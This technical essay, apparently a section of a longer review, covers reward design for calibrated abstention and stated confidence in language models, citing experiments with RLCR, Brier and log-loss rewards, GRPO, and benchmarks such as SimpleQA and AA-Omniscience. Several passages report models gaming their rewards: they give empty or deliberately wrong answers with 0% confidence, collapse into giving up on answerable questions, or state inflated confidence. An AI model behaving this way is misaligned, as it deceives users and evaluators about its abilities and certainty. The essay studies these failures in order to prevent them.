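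Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Giving that answer scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

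### Only the likeliest answer counts

The reward also targets only the likeliest answer, while cross-entropy targets the full distribution. If the question is how much rain follows input A, the correct answer is 0 mm with probability 0.7 and 10 mm with probability 0.3. A model that samples its answers in those proportions is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whereas one that always answers "0 mm" is right with probability 0.7. As in the guessing game, always giving the likeliest answer is best, so a perfectly trained model would be as certain of its answer after A as after B, even though pretraining had taught it the difference in uncertainty.

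Real training usually stops well before that point, but calibration can still get worse. The classic example, from 2023, is the decline in GPT-4's calibration mentioned earlier. But GPT-4's post-training relied heavily on human preferences, so this isn't a clean test of right-or-wrong rewards.

Newer models can be badly overconfident too. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and no reported accuracy reached 30%. Without calibration figures for the same models before post-training, we can't tell how much of this overconfidence came from the reward.

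He, He and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained two Qwen3 models on right-or-wrong rewards, then varied the accuracy that the prompt required on the questions the models chose to answer, from 0 to 90%. The models barely changed their behaviour. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of factual questions, the smaller model got only 5.2% right and fell short of the targets by an average of 39 percentage points. A model that answered every question with that accuracy would fall short by 40 points, so any abstentions hardly helped.

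### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual repair goes back to work by Chow in 1970. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns p − L × (1 − p) on average, which is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

We can call this threshold t. The table shows it for four penalties, along with the average score for answering "0 mm" after input A, which is right 70% of the time:

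| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for "0 mm" after A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

Graders can also drop the penalty and give a credit of t for abstaining. With t = 0.75, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above 75%, just as it does with L = 3, because the change only shifts and rescales the scores.

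The penalty requires the model to learn one more yes-or-no fact, which is whether its most likely answer has a probability above t. With L = 3, probabilities of 76% and 99% both lead to an answer, while 10% and 74% both lead to "I don't know". Below the threshold, the model should abstain whether the outcome is a matter of chance, as after input A, or the model only lacks the fact, as with a stranger's birthday.

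Few popular benchmarks penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its instructions may lead graders to rate "I don't know" below a response with factual errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% wrongly and abstained on most questions. If each wrong answer lost one point (L = 1), o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

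### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can adjust to a penalty only if the prompt mentions it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They combined it with a simple consistency check, in which a model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each average score without the check and then with it:

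| Model | No rubric, accuracy | Stated rubric, L = 0 | Stated rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models under ordinary grading, so a developer who wants a high leaderboard rank would leave it out, but it raises every score when the rubric is stated.

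At L = 0, where errors carry no penalty, the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers rather than abstain, so the gain there doesn't come from abstaining. At L = 1, the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 even when the question doesn't mention the penalty, so penalising errors is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty has a separate benefit, because the models abstain more when the stated threshold is higher. For GPT-5 without the check, stating the penalty of 1 raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18.

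The models still didn't abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. A score is negative exactly when the share of attempted answers that are right is below t, so fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models hardly reacted to stated penalties for wrong answers. It tested 11 models on questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should be 99% sure before it answers. The two studies might disagree because this one included older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, or because a model can work out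 many of these answers by reasoning, unlike the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

### Training with abstention rewards

Developers can also build the penalty into training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which put the threshold at 50%. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

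| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Example answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Example answers, some "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

In the third row, the researchers used "I don't know" as the target answer for questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The abstention reward worked better. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four points.

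The results were weaker on harder questions. On another dataset, MuSiQue, without retrieved documents, the model trained with the abstention reward got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored better by never answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. On logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained with no penalty was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of L = 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. On competition maths problems, raising L from 0 to 10 reduced a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

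These abstentions are useful for deciding when to ask another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the model trained with L = 10, and passed it to the model with the next lower penalty whenever the answer was "I don't know". This got 90% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, while a majority vote over 16 answers from the model with no penalty got 91% right.

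### Why a correct incentive can fail

On the logic puzzles, the model trained with L = 20 learned to abstain every time, so it scored zero. The model trained with L = 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the same penalty of 20. Answering some puzzles was therefore better than always abstaining, but the model trained with L = 20 had not learned to do so.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the model answers with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a score that training adjusts. The expected reward is s × m, where m = p − L × (1 − p) is the average gain from answering. Its slope with respect to v is

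s × (1 − s) × m.

When s is close to zero, the slope is too, even if answering would pay well.

For example, let L = 4.5, so that t is 82%, and suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance that the model gets each one right, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering gains an average of 0.45 points on each easy question but loses 3.4 on each hard one, for an overall average loss of about 1.5 points per question. If all the questions share one value of v, training lowers it for all of them. The model then stops answering the easy questions too, and the slope that could bring those answers back shrinks toward zero.

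The penalty developers usually add for moving away from the original model gives less protection against this than one might expect, because its slope fades too. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its slope is proportional to s × (1 − s) × (v − v₀), where v₀ is the original score, so it contains the same factor s × (1 − s). Meanwhile, the average reward rises smoothly from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

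This collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited set of adjustments, and the model can choose to abstain during training. If each question had its own v, training would raise v for easy questions and lower it for hard ones.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 factual questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps in its only run. The researchers had chosen the training questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also made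 the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so refusals in ordinary text may behave differently.

Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question may not have lost points overall on the questions Wei and colleagues used for training. This is plausible with retrieved documents, since the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards got 60% of the CRAG questions right. Without documents it got only 43% right, so with L = 1 answering every question would lose points overall. The model trained with the abstention reward still answered 55% of the questions without documents. If its training questions were similarly hard, it must have distinguished easy questions from hard ones well enough to avoid the collapse.

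GRPO, the training method *TruthRL* uses, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. It samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a group consists of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether L is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. A right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are rare, training therefore favours answering whenever p is above 50%, whatever penalty the developer chose. This distortion does no harm in *TruthRL*, where L = 1 and the threshold is 50% anyway.

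It does matter when one model has to follow different thresholds. He et al. wanted a model that answers only if its chance of being right is higher than a target, such as 90%, that the user states in the prompt. Wu et al. had tried this with GRPO, but their model did not respond to the target. He et al. found that most groups contained only one or two different reward values, and that dividing by the standard deviation in those groups removes the effect of the penalty's size, so they left out the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets, because L grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, and gradually increased this scaling during training.

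With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target no longer made a difference when the researchers either restored the division or applied the full scaling from the start, so the training signal seems fragile.

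Even at 81%, the model fell short of the 90% target. The shortfall was much larger on the obscure facts in SimpleQA-Verified, where a 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by 37 percentage points on average after training with the new method, about as much as one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The model trained with the new method abstained more, which reduced its losses, but it still scored worse than a model that never answers.

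In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA questions and tested three changes: larger groups, several thresholds for each question, and a reward that followed the stated threshold. Each change raised the average score, but results varied so much between three runs that none of the gains was statistically clear. Each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach. In the same team's earlier experiments, a penalised reward had clearly outperformed a right-or-wrong one.

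They also point out that the threshold t has no direct effect when no response in a group abstains. Under their scoring, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one earns −t. Changing t shifts every reward in such a group by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels the shift. A model that hardly ever abstains therefore gets little information about when it should.

The clearest gain came from training a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show, without changing the answers themselves. On TriviaQA, a filter based on the original model's own estimate of whether it was right showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. On another dataset, NQ-Open, the selector also beat the filter but scored slightly lower than always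 abstaining would have.

### Current scores with a penalty

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L = 1. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored slightly above zero. Che and colleagues count at least 33 of a little over 36 models with negative scores.

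Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so these scores understate the improvement.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which, together with its score, implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads because it usually abstains when it can't give the right answer, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 gives a wrong answer in about two thirds of such cases. If neither model changed its behavior under a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score roughly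 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly 2.

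## Rewards that score a stated confidence

A penalty for wrong answers trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above a threshold. To train the model to report that chance, developers can ask it to write a probability, called its stated confidence, beside its answer, such as "0 mm, 70%", and include a proper scoring rule for this probability in the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the squared difference between the stated confidence and this result is then subtracted as a Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected reward is

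p − [p × (1 − c)² + (1 − p) × c²] = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². The best answer is then the most likely one. After input A, "0 mm, 70%" earns 0.49 on average and "10 mm, 30%" earns 0.09. After input B, "3 mm, 100%" earns 1. Scoring the confidence restores the difference between A and B that right-or-wrong rewards remove. The target still captures less of the distribution than cross-entropy's does, because "0 mm, 70%" is also the best response after input C, and would be even if the other 30% were spread over fifty different amounts.

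### Training the confidence with or without the answer

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. The prompt mixes these with irrelevant paragraphs. For training, they removed one, both or neither of the relevant paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure about many of the questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, across groups of responses with similar stated confidence, between that confidence and the share of right answers.

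| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards stated a confidence above 90% almost every time, while the RLCR model stated confidences across the whole range. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, so this alternative takes a lot of extra compute. In a separate experiment on maths problems, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. Both models got about 73% of the problems right.

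The RLCR prompt also tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out this analysis raised the error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding it to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) trains only the model's stated confidence. The model generates an answer, which the training program treats as fixed, and then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that this number gives to the actual result, right or wrong. To keep the logarithm finite, the program treats 0 as slightly above 0% and 10 as slightly below 100%. Limiting log-loss in this way can make it improper, but with only eleven possible numbers, it only changes the probabilities that 0 and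 10 stand for.

On TriviaQA, this training reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63%. The AUROC, here the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.586 to 0.859. The method isn't designed to improve the answers, but it gives the model no incentive to make them worse.

### How a proper score can pay for wrong answers

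That risk appears when the reward also trains the answer. Under the Brier score alone, a truthful confidence has an expected penalty of p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 for "0 mm" after input A. The penalty is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. It is much easier to find an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could get a perfect score on every question by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

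Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that already answered well. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

Adding a reward for correct answers solves the problem only if that reward is large enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty counts twice. A truthful response then earns 2p² − p on average. At p = 0.3, this is 2 × 0.3² − 0.3 = −0.12, while a deliberate error at 0% earns 0. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under four rewards, each of which gives 0 for a deliberate error with a stated confidence of 0%:

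| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Minus one Brier penalty | Minus two Brier penalties | Minus log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With two Brier penalties, a model scores higher by giving up than by trying whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log-loss, the threshold is about 65%. With a single Brier penalty, a model that reports its confidence truthfully gets an expected reward of c², where c is its chance of being right. This is always positive, so trying always scores higher than giving up.

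In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards have this property. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things:

- p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0 for every p between 0 and 1.
- As c increases, f never falls and g never rises.
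- As c approaches zero, f is at least as large as g.

The first two conditions make the truth the best confidence to state. The third ensures that a model never lowers its expected reward by working to raise its chance of being right. The expected reward for a truthful response is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), and its slope is f(p) − g(p) because the other terms cancel under the first condition. The expected reward therefore never falls as p rises, as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises, it is enough to check this near zero.

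With k Brier penalties, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so k can be at most 1. With log-loss, f(c) = 1 + ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero, so the third condition fails however large the fixed reward for correctness is. Damani and colleagues had already proved that the fixed reward can be large enough for bounded scores such as the Brier score. Setting a minimum confidence bounds log-loss too.

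Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties for wrong answers in the previous section. Stating 70% is like answering in every game whose abstention threshold is below 70% and abstaining in all the others. They prove that, apart from constants, any reward meeting the three conditions is a weighted sum of the rewards from such games. For RLCR, the game with threshold t has weight 2 × (1 − t), so games with lower thresholds get more weight.

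### Do models learn to give up?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Correctness minus one Brier penalty | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
| Correctness minus two Brier penalties | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
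| Correctness minus log-loss | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| Brier score or log-loss alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The results follow the theory closely. With two penalties, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where an honest attempt was more likely to lose points. For one question in the last training batch, six of the eight responses were "Unknown" or something similar with 0% confidence, and the other two gave a real answer with 60% or 70% confidence.

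How much a model gives up depends on the questions. On the original HotpotQA, with all the evidence present, a reward with two Brier penalties lowered accuracy only from 65.7% to 65.1%. On DeepMath, a set of hard maths problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero, even on the easy problems, though the model could solve about half of those when trained on correctness alone. In theory, the model should give up only when its chance of being right is below 50%. Perhaps giving up spread from problems where it raised the reward to problems where it didn't, as abstention did in the collapse that Che and colleagues described.

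Damani and colleagues also tried log-loss. On an artificial guessing task with five options and little evidence, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. On HotpotQA, they saw no sign of deliberate errors, and the model's accuracy was 59.5%, not far below RLCR's 62.1%. But the model usually gets these questions right, so the test could easily miss a tendency to give invalid answers to harder ones.

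A reward that always favors trying to answer may favor it only slightly. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average under the correctness reward but only 0.01 under RLCR's. This may explain why Tan and colleagues found that Qwen 3 4B abstained on hard HotpotQA questions about as often after training with one Brier penalty as before. It abstained on 27% of them before training, 25% after training with the penalty, and 6% after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy on those questions was 19% with the Brier penalty and 21% with the correctness reward.

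### Leaning towards too much or too little confidence

A perfect model would state the same confidence under every strictly proper reward, but for an imperfect one, it matters how heavily the reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues compare rewards that all meet their conditions but range from lenient towards overconfidence to lenient towards underconfidence. Under the reward most lenient towards underconfidence, a right answer with stated confidence c receives a reward of c, and a wrong one receives c + ln(1 − c).

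The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 50% or 90% when the true probability is 70%. The last column shows how much the average confidence of another model, Gemma 4 E2B, exceeded its accuracy after training on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +59 points |
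| Lenient towards overconfidence | 0.006 | 0.004 | +39 points |
| Correctness minus one Brier penalty | 0.040 | 0.040 | −6 points |
| Lenient towards underconfidence | 0.047 | 0.130 | +2 points |

The results differ most between the first two rewards and the last two. The second reward is strictly proper, but both of its penalties are so small that training hardly corrects the model's initial overconfidence. The order of the last two rows is the opposite of what the theory suggests. Tan and colleagues found that confidence generally fell along the range in the other models and datasets, with one exception that they attribute to badly formatted responses.

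On the easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B reached 33% accuracy when trained with the last reward, compared with 53% with the correctness reward. The last reward meets all three conditions, so in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer badly, but a reward with the right optimum can still be hard to learn from.

### When the optimiser changes the loss

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the size of a penalty for wrong answers. It can also turn a proper reward into one that favours extreme confidence, as Bereket and Leskovec show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025).

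Their models predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Suppose the event has a 70% chance, and two responses to the same question predict 69% and 71%. The higher prediction earns 0.029 more if the event happens and 0.067 less if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both 0.020, so they cancel and the predictions stay near 70%.

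GRPO compares the two responses only after the outcome is known, and its division makes the gain and the loss the same size. The higher prediction is then rewarded 70% of the time and penalised by the same amount 30% of the time, so training pushes the predictions up. The same happens at 80% and 90%. As long as the predictions in a group are close together, GRPO in effect trains the model on the loss 1 − p from the section on cross-entropy, which favours a prediction of 100% for any event more likely than not.

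Bereket and Leskovec first tested GRPO on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". The model's predictions went to 99% for every category with a chance above one half and to 1% for every category below it. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the predictions were almost perfectly calibrated.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real experiments in which researchers had reduced a gene's activity and measured the effect on cells. The model had to give the probability of a strong effect.

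| Training method | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO, two other reinforcement learning methods, do not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy is about the same in every row because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

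The correct answer to a factual question doesn't vary between attempts. But a model that can't tell which of many similar questions it will get right is in much the same situation as if the answer did vary, so the division could presumably cause overconfidence there too. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left the division out of their training.

### Stating several answers

A single answer with a confidence leaves out the alternatives. After input A, a fuller response would be "0 mm, 70%; 10 mm, 30%". In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to respond this way. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average Brier penalty for the stated confidences.

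They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time. One task, DDXPlus, describes a patient and asks for plausible diagnoses, several of which may count as correct. The table compares the new method with ordinary RLCR, sampled three times for each patient:

| Method | Correct diagnoses per patient | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, three samples | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
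| Three answers in one response | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |

The separate samples often repeated the same diagnosis, so they covered fewer possibilities and used more computation. But the model trained to give three answers was less accurate when only its first answer counted. Its confidence in that answer was well calibrated, with an error of 0.01.

Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Each question has one correct answer, and the model's three answers included it only 27% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to far less than 100%. Instead, they tended to add up to 100%. The calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The reward penalised this overconfidence, but according to Puri and colleagues, the model didn't explore enough alternatives during training to correct it.

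### Is a calibrated number honest?

The reward depends on whether a grader accepts about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence, whereas we expect a person who says they are 70% sure to be expressing what they believe. If the grader accepted a popular misconception, a well-trained model would learn to state it with high confidence. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors can affect the confidences a model learns.

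There is some evidence that training makes a model's stated confidence better reflect information the model already has. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.817, while the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.586, so the activations contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't convey. After training, the stated confidence reached 0.859. Bani-Harouni and colleagues conclude that their method enables the model to use this internal information.

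That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the trained model's stated confidence depends on the same activations the probe uses. Training may also have taught the model new clues about which questions are difficult. A more direct test would be to alter those activations and see whether the stated confidence changes.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the RLCR model's confidences were consistent with each other. When the model analysed the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little. They then added up its confidences in different answers to the same question. These should total at most 100% if only one answer can be right, since a model can't coherently be 80% sure of each of two contradictory answers. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets, though the right-or-wrong model did considerably worse on this test.

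Calibration also carries over only partly to new kinds of question. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's calibration error is 0.21, which is less than half that of the right-or-wrong model but seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. Training on trivia with the method in *Rewarding Doubt* reduced the error on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions the error stayed at about 0.29, although the AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

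A low calibration error on a new dataset can be a coincidence. The right-or-wrong model of Damani and colleagues always states a confidence between 85% and 100%, so it seems well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it happens to get about 90% of the questions right.

The stated confidence also doesn't show why the model is unsure. The best confidence is 70% both for "0 mm" after input A, where the remaining 30% is due to chance, and for a half-remembered date that the model could look up. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

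The written analysis could explain the difference, but it affects the reward only through the number that follows. On maths problems, the analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, which made its analyses more specific and reduced the calibration error from 0.10 to 0.08. Bereket and Leskovec likewise caution that their calibrated predictions don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty.

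It isn't settled how a model should respond when a question lacks necessary information. Tan and colleagues describe two options. The model could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could guess, state a confidence near 0% and point out what is missing. In their experiments, the grader counted "not enough information" as wrong even when the information was missing, so a model that gave this answer could avoid a penalty only by stating 0% confidence.
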